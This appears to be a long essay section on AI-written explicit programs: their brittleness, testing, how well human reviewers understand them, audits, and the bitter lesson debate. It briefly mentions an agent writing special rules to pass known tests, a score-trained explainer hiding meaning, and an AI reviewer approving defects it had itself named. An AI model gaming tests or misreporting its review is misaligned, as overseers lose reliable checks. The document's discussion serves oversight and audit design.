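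Even a small change in the problem can make a system perform much worse. Liu and colleagues evolved a bin-packing rule without the written explanations that their method normally uses. On problems with 5,000 items, the size used in its development, the rule used 3.2 percent more bins than the minimum. On problems with 1,000 items and bins of the same size, it used 149 percent more than the minimum.

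Sim and colleagues also tried to repair all five evolved rules by adjusting their constants. They found no better settings for one rule. The average performance of the other four changed by no more than 2.5 percent in either direction, and they concluded that tuning could not fix the specialization. But they tuned each rule on new problems of the type it had evolved on, so the tuning did not select for better results on other types. A better test would give the tuner, or a coding agent, some examples of the unfamiliar items.

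Their argument about cost has also weakened. They cite an estimate of $800 to $1,400 for a FunSearch experiment and ask whether a narrowly specialized rule is worth that much. Lv and colleagues' later design runs cost a few cents in model use, so a company could now afford a separate rule for each type of item. It would need a reliable way to recognize the type and a safe default, such as Best-Fit, for when it could not.

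### How neural networks compare

Neural networks can also fail badly when conditions change, as the robot model π₀.₅ did on the altered LIBERO tasks. Liu and colleagues compared an explicit rule for route planning with neural networks. They evolved the rule on problems with randomly scattered stops, the same kind the networks had trained on, then tested both on standard problems with other layouts without retraining the networks. On one of six problems, the network POMO found a route within 0.01 percent of the shortest known, but on another its route was 13.7 percent longer than the shortest known. The evolved rule's routes were never more than 0.42 percent longer on any of the six. Much of this stability may come from the surrounding program, which uses the rule to guide up to a minute of general search and can correct some of the rule's bad suggestions.

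Either kind of system can be the more brittle one. A harmless change of format can make a program read the wrong place in a list and fail completely, and a network with a fixed number of inputs cannot accept the new format at all. The two differ most clearly in how they are repaired. Zhang and colleagues restored the grid-world programs with no practice steps, while networks normally need new training. But training can succeed where a revision fails. In the marine battles with a sight radius of 5, the network won 95.3 percent and the revised program won 1.7 percent.

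A fair test would have three stages. Researchers would first change a condition and run both systems as they are. They would then test again after giving each system a small repair budget, measured in both money and practice, and once more after giving each a large one. The StarCraft results mix these stages because they compare a network that had probably trained in the new conditions with an unchanged program and a revised one that had not practiced.

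### When cheap repair is enough

If an agent can fix a program in minutes, the program's owner might accept some brittleness. This is reasonable only if someone notices each failure, the owner can afford the whole process of finding and fixing it, and the fix arrives before the failure causes serious harm.

Poor results are harder to notice than a crash. A packing rule that wastes half its bins may go unnoticed for months if nobody compares it with Best-Fit. MYCIN's advice on cholera would have looked like any other recommendation, and only a physician who already knew how to treat the disease would have noticed the omission.

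The yearly cost of failures can be written as

$$\frac{F}{1-b}\,(dt + k),$$

where $F$ is the number of original failures a year, $d$ is the harm each one does per day, $t$ is the number of days before it is noticed and fixed, and $k$ is the cost of a repair. The fraction $b$ is the chance that a repair causes another failure, which then needs a repair of its own.

Suppose the repair-routing program has 12 failures a year, each costing $200 a day for ten days, and no repair causes another failure. If an engineer charges $1,000 for each repair, the failures cost $36,000 a year. If an agent charges $50 instead, the total falls to $24,600. If better monitoring also cuts the ten days to one, it falls to $3,000. If half of all repairs caused a new failure, each of these totals would double.

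Cheap repair is therefore most useful where failures are visible and reversible, as in scheduling or games. It helps little when a robot injures someone the first time it encounters an unfamiliar object. Some failures also need more than a quick edit, as in the battle with 27 marines. The owner then needs a way to operate the system safely while an agent or engineer redesigns it.

### A test procedure

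A buyer can test for these problems before release and after every later change. The steps below use the repair-routing program as an example.

1. **Declare the design envelope.** Write down the conditions the program is meant to handle, such as the number of requests a day, the types of equipment, the districts and the number of crews on duty. A coding agent can draft part of this list by looking for fixed numbers and lists in the code, such as the eight numbered marines. Dispatchers should add assumptions that the code does not mention, for example that the roads are open.

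2. **Vary one assumption at a time.** Double the number of requests, remove a crew or add an unknown type of boiler, and keep everything else the same. If performance falls, the cause is then clear. With ten assumptions and two changed values for each, this takes 20 tests. Testing every pair of changes takes another 180 and can reveal some interactions. Testing every combination would take 59,049, so engineers have to choose which larger combinations are likely or dangerous.

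3. **Hold some conditions out from the agent.** Someone other than the agent should choose a few changes and keep both the conditions and the results secret until the program is final. Otherwise the agent can write a special rule for each test. If the owner uses a failure from this set to guide a repair, that condition is no longer held out and needs a replacement.

4. **Detect inputs outside the envelope.** The program should check for unknown categories, missing values and numbers beyond the declared range before it applies any rule. MYCIN did this when it answered "unrecognized response" to the name of a new bacterium. One of the StarCraft programs does the opposite. It recognizes inputs of three lengths and treats any other length as if it came from a fourth map. Range checks will not catch everything, since cholera was a valid input for MYCIN, so the program should also flag unusual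 combinations of ordinary values.

5. **Define a fallback.** A request that fails the checks could go to a dispatcher, and a packing program could switch to Best-Fit. The owner must make sure that the fallback can handle the load. If 2 percent of a million yearly requests go to dispatchers and each takes three minutes, they will need 1,000 hours a year. During a flood, most of those hours might fall in the same week.

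6. **Retest old cases after every repair.** Run the original tests, all the changed conditions and every past failure again, and keep the old version if the new one is worse. This would have caught the revision that lowered the marines' success from 97.7 to 71.3 percent. It would also show whether a program revised for a 5-by-5 view still works with the original 7-by-7 view, which Zhang and colleagues do not report.

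An agent can do some of this testing while it is still designing the program. For one maze task, Zhang and colleagues gave their agent only recordings and source code. The agent built an approximate model of how the character moves and used it to compare nine controllers from 2,970 starting positions. It repeated the comparison with the character responding 10 percent more strongly and 10 percent more weakly to commands. It then chose the controller that scored best in its worst case, with penalties for arriving late or passing too close to walls. That controller planned its route with a wider safety margin.

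Such checks can miss the same problems the agent misses. In a walking task, the agent compared controllers on recorded movements near a standing start and chose one that predicted them slightly better than a simpler controller did. On separate recordings, the chosen controller's error was 17 percent higher than the simpler one's.

The number of tests limits what a clean result can prove. If a program passes $n$ independent tests without a failure, the highest failure rate $p$ that is still reasonably consistent with this result, at 95 percent confidence, satisfies

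$$(1-p)^n = 0.05,$$

which gives a $p$ of roughly $3/n$. After 300 successes in a row, the true failure rate could still be about 1 percent, or 10,000 wrong decisions in a million requests. Even this limit applies only to conditions like those in the tests. Three hundred successes on ordinary days say almost nothing about the first day of a flood.

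## Checking whether people can understand what the machine wrote

A person who understands a program can reason about cases that no test has covered, which is a large part of the argument for explicit systems. But there are several ways to understand a program, and code may be easy to understand in one way but not in others.

### Four kinds of legibility

Someone who studies a program may be able to do any of the following:

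- **Read a line.** They can tell what one instruction does.
- **Predict the output.** They can work out what the whole program will do with a given input.
- **Explain why it works.** They know the reason for each rule and number, so they can tell when it will stop working.
- **Prove a limit.** They can show that no input will ever make the program do a particular thing.

The ability to rule out certain outputs is partly independent of the ability to predict the actual one. A reader can glance at a medical program's list of permitted treatments and prove that it will never recommend homeopathy, without knowing which treatment it will recommend.

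Zachary Lipton drew a similar distinction for machine learning in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). A model has simulatability if people can follow the whole model, decomposability if they can make sense of its components, and algorithmic transparency if they understand the algorithm that trained it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) describes simulatability more concretely as a person's ability to inspect the entire model at once and calculate its output. A large rule system can easily be decomposable but not simulatable. As *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) points out, nobody can work out a decision in their head from a very large number of rules, however simple each one is.

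Machine-written code complicates Lipton's third category, algorithmic transparency. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) holds that a simulatable model is always decomposable and algorithmically transparent too. This is true if "algorithm" means the steps from input to output. But if it means the process that produced the model, as it does for Lipton, the claim fails for a ten-line program written by a coding agent. A person can follow every line, but nobody fully understands the language model that chose them, so reviewers have to check the program without relying on knowledge of how it was produced.

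### A retreat rule with unexplained numbers

Zhang and colleagues inspected their agent's StarCraft programs and called the rules interpretable. One program commands three long-range stalkers and five close-range zealots against three stalkers and six zealots. Let $d$ be the distance from a stalker to the nearest enemy zealot it can see, and $k$ the number of steps since its last recorded attack. The stalker retreats if

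$$d < 2.8 \quad \text{or} \quad (k < 4 \ \text{and}\ d < 5.7).$$

Anyone who can read the formula can predict that, with a zealot 4 units away, a stalker that attacked two steps ago will retreat, and one that attacked six steps ago will stay and attack if it has a target in range. They can also predict that both will retreat if the zealot is 2.5 units away.

The general idea is also easy to explain. A stalker that backs away between shots can hurt zealots while staying out of their reach. The tactic seems to work. Zhang and colleagues report that the program lost 39 percent of its units on this map, while the trained network lost nearly all of its own.

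The numbers are harder to explain. The code gives no reason for choosing 2.8 over 2.5 or 3.5. The 5.7 is just under the units' shooting range of 6, which may be the reason or a coincidence. Four steps might be the time a stalker needs to reload. If so, an engineer would know to change the number when the weapon changed. If the agent kept it only because it scored well, the engineer would have to search for a new value.

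The full program has many more such numbers. For the first 24 steps, a retreating stalker gets a slight push towards the bottom of the map. The zealots start by walking up for six steps and then right for eight. When choosing which enemy stalker to attack, a zealot takes the one with the lowest value of

$$0.2\,h + 0.1\,s + 2 \cdot \frac{d}{9},$$

where $h$ and $s$ are the fractions of health and shields the enemy has left and $d$ is now the distance to that enemy. The formula uses all three, but distance matters far more. The difference between full health and almost none counts for only as much as 0.9 map units.

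The program for eight marines has an even stranger rule, which moves marine number 5 up on the fourth step if marine number 3 is just behind it. No comment explains why. Elsewhere in the same program, a comment does explain why a marine assumes that each teammate will contribute half a shot. Marines fire about every two decisions, and a marine can't see whether the others have reloaded. So the agent can record its reasons but doesn't always do it.

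A program's development history can supply some of the missing reasons. In a program for a two-legged walker, the agent lowered a speed threshold from 0.29 to 0.22 after the robot fell because its body had moved ahead of its supporting foot. An owner who keeps that record knows what the number is for. Without a record, engineers can vary a number and rerun the tests. If the stalkers win just as often with any value from 2.5 to 3.5, the exact choice of 2.8 hardly matters.

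A reader can prove some things about the retreat rule without knowing the reason for its numbers. In the printed program, the retreat check comes before every instruction that could make a stalker attack, so on this map a stalker never attacks while it can see an enemy zealot within 2.8 units. But a reader can't prove that the stalker gets away, because the program makes it stand still if every direction is blocked.

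### Two packing rules that FunSearch wrote

FunSearch's developers claim that its programs "tend to be interpretable". Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, examined this claim for FunSearch's bin-packing rules. They distinguish reading a program from interpreting it, and ask whether someone looking at the code could have predicted that it would beat Best-Fit, the standard rule of putting each item in the fullest bin that has room for it.

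They found one rule, c12, fairly easy to interpret. FunSearch had evolved it for items of size 20 to 100 and bins of size 150. It is a list of 11 conditions on how much space would remain in a bin, and its behavior comes down to two steps:

1. If the item would leave 7 units or less in some bin, use the bin with the tightest fit.
2. Otherwise, use the first bin in which it would leave more than 21.

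The rule never leaves between 7 and 21 units free in a bin, and Herrmann and Pallez found that ten lines of the code had no effect in practice. They also explained why the rule works. No item is smaller than 20 units, so 15 units left in a bin would be wasted. Leaving more space open helps if many items are still to come. c12 used about 2 percent fewer bins than Best-Fit on problems with 500 items, but it did worse than Best-Fit on problems with fewer than 90.

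The other rule, c14, is much shorter. Herrmann and Pallez print its code in their slides, *Interpretability of LLM-evolved heuristics* (2025). For an item of size $s$ and a bin with $b$ units of space left, when an empty bin holds $c$, it first calculates

$$f = \frac{(b-c)^2}{s} + \frac{b^2}{s^2} + \frac{b^2}{s^3}.$$

It then makes $f$ negative unless the item would fill the bin exactly. Finally, it subtracts the score of the previous bin in the list from each bin's score and chooses the bin with the highest result.

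Each step is simple arithmetic, but the last one, a subtraction, makes the rule very hard to follow. Suppose an item of size 20 arrives, and three bins have 60, 40 and 100 units left, in that order. The bins score about −89, −184 and −26 before the subtraction and −89, −95 and 158 after it, so the item goes into the third bin, which is empty. If the first two bins swap places, the final scores are −184, 95 and 63, and the item goes into the bin with 60 units left, even though each bin has as much space as before.

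Herrmann and Pallez could not work out c14's overall behavior from its code. They ran it on 50,000 items and compared its choices with those of Worst-Fit, a rule that uses the emptiest open bin. After several rounds of experiments, they concluded that c14 roughly does the following:

1. Use a bin that the item fills exactly, if there is one.
2. Otherwise, use the emptiest open bin in which the item would leave more than about 20 units.
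3. If there is no such bin, open a new one.

The threshold of about 20 appears nowhere in the code. They note that they would have had to run the same kind of experiments to understand a black box.

Herrmann and Pallez then wrote a simple rule based on the same idea, with two adjustable thresholds. With the best thresholds for each type of item, it used 0.71 percent fewer bins than c12 and 0.12 percent fewer than c14. Tuning took minutes on a laptop. In this case, the clearer program also performed slightly better. But they acknowledge that knowing Best-Fit could be beaten may have helped them, and they had FunSearch's rules to study.

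Their verdict on interpretability is two experts' judgment of a few programs, and it wasn't tested with other readers. It still shows that a short program can be opaque. Google's rule for assigning jobs to machines is also a single short formula, but each term has a clear purpose.

### What the LINT score measures

Researchers who build programmatic policies often print one and call it interpretable. *LINT* (Bashir, 2024) gives the example of a program for driving a race car that multiplies sensor readings by constants such as 3.97 and 48.79.

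Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, proposed an automatic measure called the LINT score. It takes four steps:

1. A language model, the explainer, describes the program in ordinary language, without going line by line.
2. A second model, the verifier, checks the description for programming terms. If it finds any, the explainer tries again.
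3. A third model, the reconstructor, writes a new program from the description.
4. Software compares how the two programs behave.

If $E$ is the explainer, $R$ the reconstructor and $B$ a measure of similar behavior, the score for program $\pi$ is

$$B\big(\pi,\ R(E(\pi))\big).$$

The reconstructor makes five attempts, and the best one counts. The idea is that if a plain description carries enough information to rebuild the program, people can probably understand the program too.

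Bashir and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 on 20 machine-written programs for a strategy game. The rebuilt programs chose the same action as the originals in about 94 percent of situations. Randomly chosen programs for the same map agreed with the originals 73 percent of the time, and programs that GPT-4 wrote without a description agreed 34 percent of the time. Adding 10 lines that did not change what each original did lowered the rebuilt programs' agreement to 87 percent, and adding 23 lowered it to 73 percent.

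That last result matters for code written by agents, which often contains lines that do nothing. Besides the dead lines in c12, the StarCraft program for stalkers and zealots includes marine rules that never execute on that map.

But a program can have a high LINT score even if people don't understand it. Bashir and colleagues assumed that obscured code is harder to understand, without testing human readers. They also warn that a language model may have knowledge that the intended audience lacks. A stronger model might raise the score by rebuilding programs that people still cannot follow.

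A high score also doesn't show that anyone understands the reasons behind the program. The explainer is allowed to include numbers, so it could pass on 2.8 and 5.7, and the reconstructor could copy them perfectly without anyone knowing where they came from. Because the comparison uses situations from ordinary games, a harmful rule that applies once in a million steps would barely affect the score. Bashir and colleagues also warn against training systems to maximize the score, since the explainer might learn to pass on the program in a form that people cannot read. They still consider studies with people the gold standard.

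### How well people understand and review AI-written code

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports such a study with 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short piece of Java code alone and another with a chatbot's help. The researchers then planted errors, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, in both pieces and in a third that the participant had never seen. Participants had to find the errors without running the code.

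| | Own code | Code made with a chatbot | Unfamiliar code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Share of marked errors that were false alarms | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

Using the chatbot reduced participants' understanding somewhat but saved time overall. They finished programming in about 14 and a half minutes on average, instead of almost 25, and took only half a minute longer to search for errors afterward. The results for unfamiliar code are the better guide to reviewing an agent's work, because the reviewer has usually not written any of it. If a reviewer has a 66.9 percent chance of finding each error, and the chances are independent, they will find all five errors in a program only 13 percent of the time. The pieces of code in the study were short, and participants knew they contained errors.

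Some other experiments suggest that people learn less about code they did not write. Oertel and colleagues cite a study of 54 students in which those who built a website with a coding agent remembered and understood much less of their own code than those who used a chatbot. Another study they cite, with 21 participants, found no major difference between working with and without AI. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), 15 people using GitHub's Copilot worked faster on an existing program but understood it no better, and ten of them said Copilot had not helped them understand it.

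Reviewers could read less by checking short formal statements about what a program should do. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 86 programmers. Each saw a function, a description of it and a machine-written assertion, which is a line of code that raises an error if the function's result breaks a stated condition. They accepted 74 percent of the correct assertions but rejected only 49 percent of the incorrect ones, about what they would get by chance. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 either way.

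In one case, the function returned the elements that two lists had in common, and an incorrect assertion failed when one list contained the same element twice. Only 10 percent of the participants who saw that assertion noticed the problem, while 92 percent of those who saw the correct version recognized it as correct. More experienced programmers did no better overall. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the assertions. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but reviewers may be no better at spotting mistakes when they are rare.

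Evidence from everyday software work is less controlled. According to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), human reviewers exchange 11.8 percent more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports a likely explanation from practitioners. AI-written code often comes without the reasons for its design, and reviewers have no author to ask, so they must work out the intention themselves. The study also hypothesizes that reviewers look less closely at code that seems plausible.

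Code that is easy to read can still be unsafe. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared more than 500,000 code samples. The AI-generated code was generally simpler and more repetitive than the human-written code, but it had more unused parts and more high-risk security vulnerabilities.

### The problem of scale

Suppose a careful reviewer reads 300 lines an hour. The StarCraft program for stalkers and zealots takes less than an hour to read, but a system of 100,000 lines takes 333 hours, or more than eight weeks of full-time work. At $100 an hour, one reading costs $33,300. If agents rewrite a tenth of the system each month, reading the changes takes another 33 hours a month.

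Even this reading would miss many faults. If the system's 100,000 lines had one fault per 1,000 lines, a reviewer who found 67 percent of the faults would miss 33 of the 100. The real number would probably be higher, because participants in the experiment examined one short piece at a time, and faults in a large system can depend on lines that are far apart.

At the same speed, one person would need about 22 years to read the 13 million lines of the Fermat proof. Nobody has to, because Lean checks everything except the one-line statement of the theorem, but few other programs have a purpose that can be stated in one line.

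### What each remedy assures

Developers can make review easier in at least five ways, which give different assurances.

| Remedy | What it assures | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Size limit | Someone has time to read everything | The reader's attention, and any library or neural network the program calls |
| Simplification | Fewer rules and numbers to understand | The tests showing that behavior did not change |
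| Explanation | Nothing by itself, though it can guide a reader | The person or model that wrote it |
| Tests | Correct results in the cases tested | Whoever chose the cases and the expected answers |
| Machine-checked proof | A stated property holds for every input | The statement, the proof checker, and the match between the proof's version of the program and the one in use |

A limit on the number of lines is easy to enforce, but an agent could meet it by packing its logic into dense formulas like c14, without making it easier to understand. The rules therefore also need to limit how much each part depends on the others.

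Simplification often helps the most for the effort involved, because it improves every kind of legibility. Herrmann and Pallez reduced c12 to two thresholds. On 500-item problems, the simpler version used the same number of bins as the original in 69 percent of cases and differed by one bin in the rest. An agent can do much of this work by deleting a line, rerunning the tests and keeping the deletion if the results don't change. But a line that seems useless may be there for a rare emergency, so someone has to review the proposed deletions.

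Explanations are the weakest remedy. In the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, comments describing the assertions did not help overall, even when they were accurate. People who saw comments that left out part of a condition were less accurate than people who saw complete comments, and more confident than people who saw none. A reviewer can use an explanation to decide where to look, but then has to check it against the code.

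A language model can also review another model's code, and can read 100,000 lines without getting tired. But people then have to trust the reviewing model both to find defects and to reject the code that has them. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Claude Haiku at its high effort setting accepted 28 incorrect code changes, including 16 where its own review had named the defect. People who use such a reviewer should read its comments as well as its verdict.

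Proof can replace much of the reading. If a proof checker has confirmed that a stalker never attacks while a visible zealot is within 2.8 units, a reviewer can rely on that without understanding the other rules or trusting the agent that wrote the proof. But a proof about the program's commands does not show that the game or a robot will respond as expected. The proof is also useful only if the formal statement says what the reviewer meant, so it still matters that people are poor judges of formal conditions.

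Concrete examples may help with that. Kaufman and colleagues asked ten more programmers to think aloud as they judged assertions. The programmers were wrong in 7 of the 12 responses that involved intuition. Those who thought an assertion was incorrect usually confirmed this by finding an input that made it fail. A specialist who can't read a formal statement can still decide whether particular results should be allowed, and software can then check that the statement gives the same answers.

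### An audit with a pass condition

The following audit combines these remedies, using the repair-routing program as an example and assuming that a mistake could hurt someone. The owner should set the pass conditions before anyone sees the results.

1. **List what the program must never do.** Dispatchers and safety staff write this list without looking at the code. For example, the program must never send a gas leak to a crew without gas training. An agent turns each item into a formal statement, and the staff supply at least 20 examples of allowed and forbidden decisions for each. *Pass:* every statement sorts all of its examples correctly.

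2. **Simplify the program.** An agent removes unused code and suggests simpler rules. It also lists every constant with its reason, such as a regulation, a measurement or a test result. Software changes each constant by 10 percent in both directions and reruns the tests. *Pass:* a person has approved each deletion, and no constant that noticeably affects the results lacks a reason.

3. **Have people predict its decisions.** Three reviewers who did not build the program study it and then predict what it will do in 100 new cases, without running it. Half the cases should be close to a threshold or involve several rules. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes a survey that measured understanding in a similar way, by asking people for a formula's output and for how it behaves when one variable changes. A dispatcher who hasn't seen the code should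 try the same cases, because a high score means little if the requirements alone give away the answers. *Pass:* each reviewer makes at most four mistakes and does clearly better than the dispatcher. Four mistakes in 100 is good evidence, at 95 percent confidence, that a reviewer would be right more than 90 percent of the time on such cases.

4. **Plant faults.** Someone outside the review team adds 30 faults to a copy of the program, including a few that take effect only for a rare combination of inputs, as a deliberate backdoor would. The reviewers can use tests, search tools and AI reviewers. *Pass:* together they find all 30. This is a demanding standard. If three people each had a 67 percent chance of finding each fault and worked independently, they would find all 30 in only about a third of audits, so they would need good tools as well as careful reading.

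5. **Prove the limits.** A proof checker confirms each statement from the first step for every input the program accepts. If there are few enough possible inputs, software can simply try them all. *Pass:* there are no exceptions and no unproved assumptions, apart from a written list that the owner has accepted, such as "the database of crew training is correct".

The program passes only if it meets all five conditions. If it fails, the owner can simplify it or limit it to making suggestions for a dispatcher to approve, and then repeat the audit with new cases and new faults. Every change after the audit should trigger the tests and proofs again, and a person should read the changed lines. Once a fifth of the program has changed, the whole audit is due again. About half of XCON's rules changed every year, so it would have needed a new audit roughly every five months.

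For a program of 3,000 lines, three reviewers would need about 30 hours to read the code and, at two minutes a case, 10 hours to make their predictions. That would cost $4,000, not counting the work of preparing the cases, faults and proofs. For 100,000 lines, the reading alone would take 1,000 hours and cost $100,000, which is more than the $60,000 budgeted in the earlier cost example for all human specification and first review.

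## Judging whether these results reverse the bitter lesson

Coding agents have written explicit programs that beat trained networks at some tasks and lost to them at others. People can agree on these results and still disagree about whether they refute Sutton, because "the bitter lesson" now refers to several claims.

### Three claims that share a name

Consider AlphaEvolve's rule for assigning jobs to Google's machines. Language models and an evolutionary search built it, but the thing that runs in the data centers is a four-term formula made for a single purpose. Whether the rule supports Sutton depends on which of these claims is at issue:

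- **Building.** General methods that use a lot of computation produce better systems than engineers who work from their knowledge of a domain.
- **Running.** The system that finally does the work should be general or learned, and not explicit code for one job.
- **Knowledge.** A system should contain what machines discover, and not what people already know.

Sutton's 2019 essay makes the claims about building and knowledge. He writes that the search for good approximations should be "by our methods, not by us".

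"The Bitter Lesson" is much less about how finished programs run than about how they are built. The chess program that beat Kasparov was explicit code for one game, yet Sutton counts it as a success for general methods. So a specialized program written as explicit code isn't by itself a counterexample. But Sutton also values methods that improve with more computation, and some finished programs can't improve that way. Weng's Breakout player would score no higher on a faster computer, whereas the Ant program could use the extra speed to test more movements before each step.

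| System | What built it | What runs | Where its knowledge came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCON | Engineers | Explicit rules | DEC's experts |
| Weng's Breakout player | A language model, through trial and error | Explicit rules | Geometry from the model's training, and settings found through play |
| Google's scheduling rule | Language models and evolutionary search | A formula | The engineers' earlier rule, and tests in a simulator |
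| Rules drafted from clinical guidelines | A language model | Explicit rules | The specialists who wrote the guidelines |

Only XCON conflicts with Sutton's claim about building. The guideline rules rely on human knowledge nearly as much as XCON did, because the system still contains what specialists already knew, even though a language model has replaced the knowledge engineer. If such a system succeeded widely, it would be a better counterexample to the bitter lesson than Google's formula.

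### What Sutton has said since 2025

In the 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton called it an interesting question whether language models are a case of the bitter lesson, since they use massive computation but also build in a great deal of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of an approach that relied on human knowledge and was eventually surpassed.

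Patel asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and add experience later. Sutton replied that researchers could have combined human knowledge with scalable methods in every earlier case, but in practice they got locked into the human-knowledge approach and lost to others whose methods scaled better. He said he was speculating about why this happened.

Sutton returned to the subject in a lecture at MIT, which the student newspaper The Tech covered in *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). He argued that an intelligent agent must become more complex while it is in use, by setting itself problems and forming its own concepts, though its core design might take only about five pages of code. He also predicted that future textbooks would accept some built-in domain knowledge but put more weight on an agent's ability to develop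 its own.

In July, Sutton left John Carmack's company Keen to start a laboratory for AI that learns in real time (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said that the bitter lesson allows "fancy algorithms" as long as they scale with computation and not with human input. He again described language models as both a positive and a negative example of the lesson.

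Sutton comes closest in these conversations to discussing machine-written specialist systems in his exchange with Patel about millions of AI researchers. His other remarks suggest two ways to judge such systems. One is by how much human work they need. Javed, who founded the laboratory with Sutton, asked who would produce synthetic training data if the engineers at the big AI companies went on vacation. He made a similar point about self-driving cars, whose engineers have to correct the simulator whenever they find that it differs from the road.

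AlphaEvolve would do only moderately well on that question. It can run for days unattended, but a person has to supply the evaluator and decide what kind of program to evolve. Novikov and colleagues found that the best kind varies. They suspect that highly symmetric problems suit programs that construct a solution directly, while other problems suit programs that search for one. Stronger models may not take over setting goals soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as brilliant at very hard problems but bad at working out what the user wanted.

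The other is to ask whether the system keeps learning. The Decoder reports Sutton's complaint that today's models receive their knowledge at design time, which also applies to a frozen program. In Weng's full proposal, however, an agent would keep reading failures, editing rules and testing the edits for as long as the system was in service. Sutton's own method for continual learning works a little like this. It keeps adding units with random weights to a network, and further training determines which ones are useful. A coding agent's proposals are much better informed than random ones, but the information comes largely from human writing, and the agent's own weights stay the same. Weng's method therefore provides the continual revision Sutton wants, but not the independence from human knowledge.

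### Four readings of the evidence

On one reading, the results show that Sutton was right. The language models learned to program through general training at enormous scale, without anyone building in routines for Breakout, logic formulas or turbulent flow. The specialist code is their output, as a move is the output of a chess search. Stronger general models also write better specialist programs. On the robot planning problems described earlier, GPT-6 Astra's programs succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Novikov and colleagues come close to this reading when they stress that AlphaEvolve outdid a more specialized system despite being general-purpose.

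Others could call the same results a reversal, because buyers care about the system that does the work. For years, people took the bitter lesson as practical advice to train a network rather than write rules. Google tried reinforcement learning for its data centers and chose a formula instead. Weng gives historical support for this reading in *Learning Beyond Gradients*, arguing that many old heuristics were too expensive to maintain rather than too weak.

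A more cautious reading is that explicit code has made a limited revival. It does well where a compact set of rules captures the task and clear feedback shows what went wrong, and badly elsewhere. Weng also supports this reading, doubting in the same essay that code can handle complex perception or generalize over long tasks. This reading fits the results best, since agents' programs did very well in grid worlds and packing problems, where a few variables matter, and poorly with a simulated hand that had to hammer a nail.

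The revival could also be temporary. Engineers build a specialized system because the current general model is too weak, slow or expensive, and the next general model makes it unnecessary. In *Artisanal shims for the bitter lesson age*, Raykar therefore advises developers to build parts by hand when a model isn't yet good enough, but to make those parts especially easy to remove.

The results can both vindicate and reverse the bitter lesson, because a general learner can build the best system and that system can be an explicit program. Evidence can settle the remaining disagreement, which is about how many tasks explicit programs will be best at and for how long.

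### AlphaEvolve and the earlier matrix specialist

Multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices, or tables of numbers, takes 64 multiplications by the school method and 49 by Volker Strassen's 1969 method. The saving grows with matrix size, because a program can treat a large matrix as a 4-by-4 arrangement of blocks and apply the method again inside each block. With six levels of blocks, saving one multiplication in 49 at each level removes about 12 percent of the total.

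Google DeepMind had already built a reinforcement learning system, AlphaTensor, specifically to find methods for multiplying matrices. AlphaEvolve can work on any problem whose solutions can be scored automatically, yet it improved on the best known results for 14 kinds of matrix multiplication. For 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers, it found a method that uses 48 multiplications, the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm in that setting in 56 years.

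This is good evidence for vindication as a claim about how to build algorithms. It is not evidence about whether explicit programs beat networks, because AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve both searched for explicit procedures. It also suggests refining the temporary reading. AlphaTensor, the specialized system, lost its lead in less than three years, but the kind of algorithm it produced is as useful as before. Better general models may replace the tools that make specialist algorithms long before they replace the algorithms themselves.

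The comparison uses published results from systems with unequal budgets, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from generality and how much from newer models or more computation. This matters less than usual for Sutton's argument, because he expects a general method to benefit from newer models and more computation.

### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve every game. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, describes two versions of the harness (the software around the model) in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The provider adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories.

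The difference is large, according to ARC Prize's scores for GPT-6 Astra and Faisal's (2026) scores for later models, in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Someone who favors hand-built systems could point out that software written by engineers raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score by about 30 points. Strands Agents, which develops an open-source harness, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 percent with that harness, compared with an official score of 30.16 percent. The two runs may not have used the same games.

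But the adapter contains no knowledge of the games, and it would work the same way for a model writing software or planning a trip. It mainly saves the model from working out the same things again. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that on games solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49 percent fewer tokens. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 percent even when the model's reasoning effort was set to "none". The adapter is general engineering that gets more out of the available computation, which Sutton's definition permits. These results are therefore little evidence about whether explicit knowledge of a domain is worth writing down.

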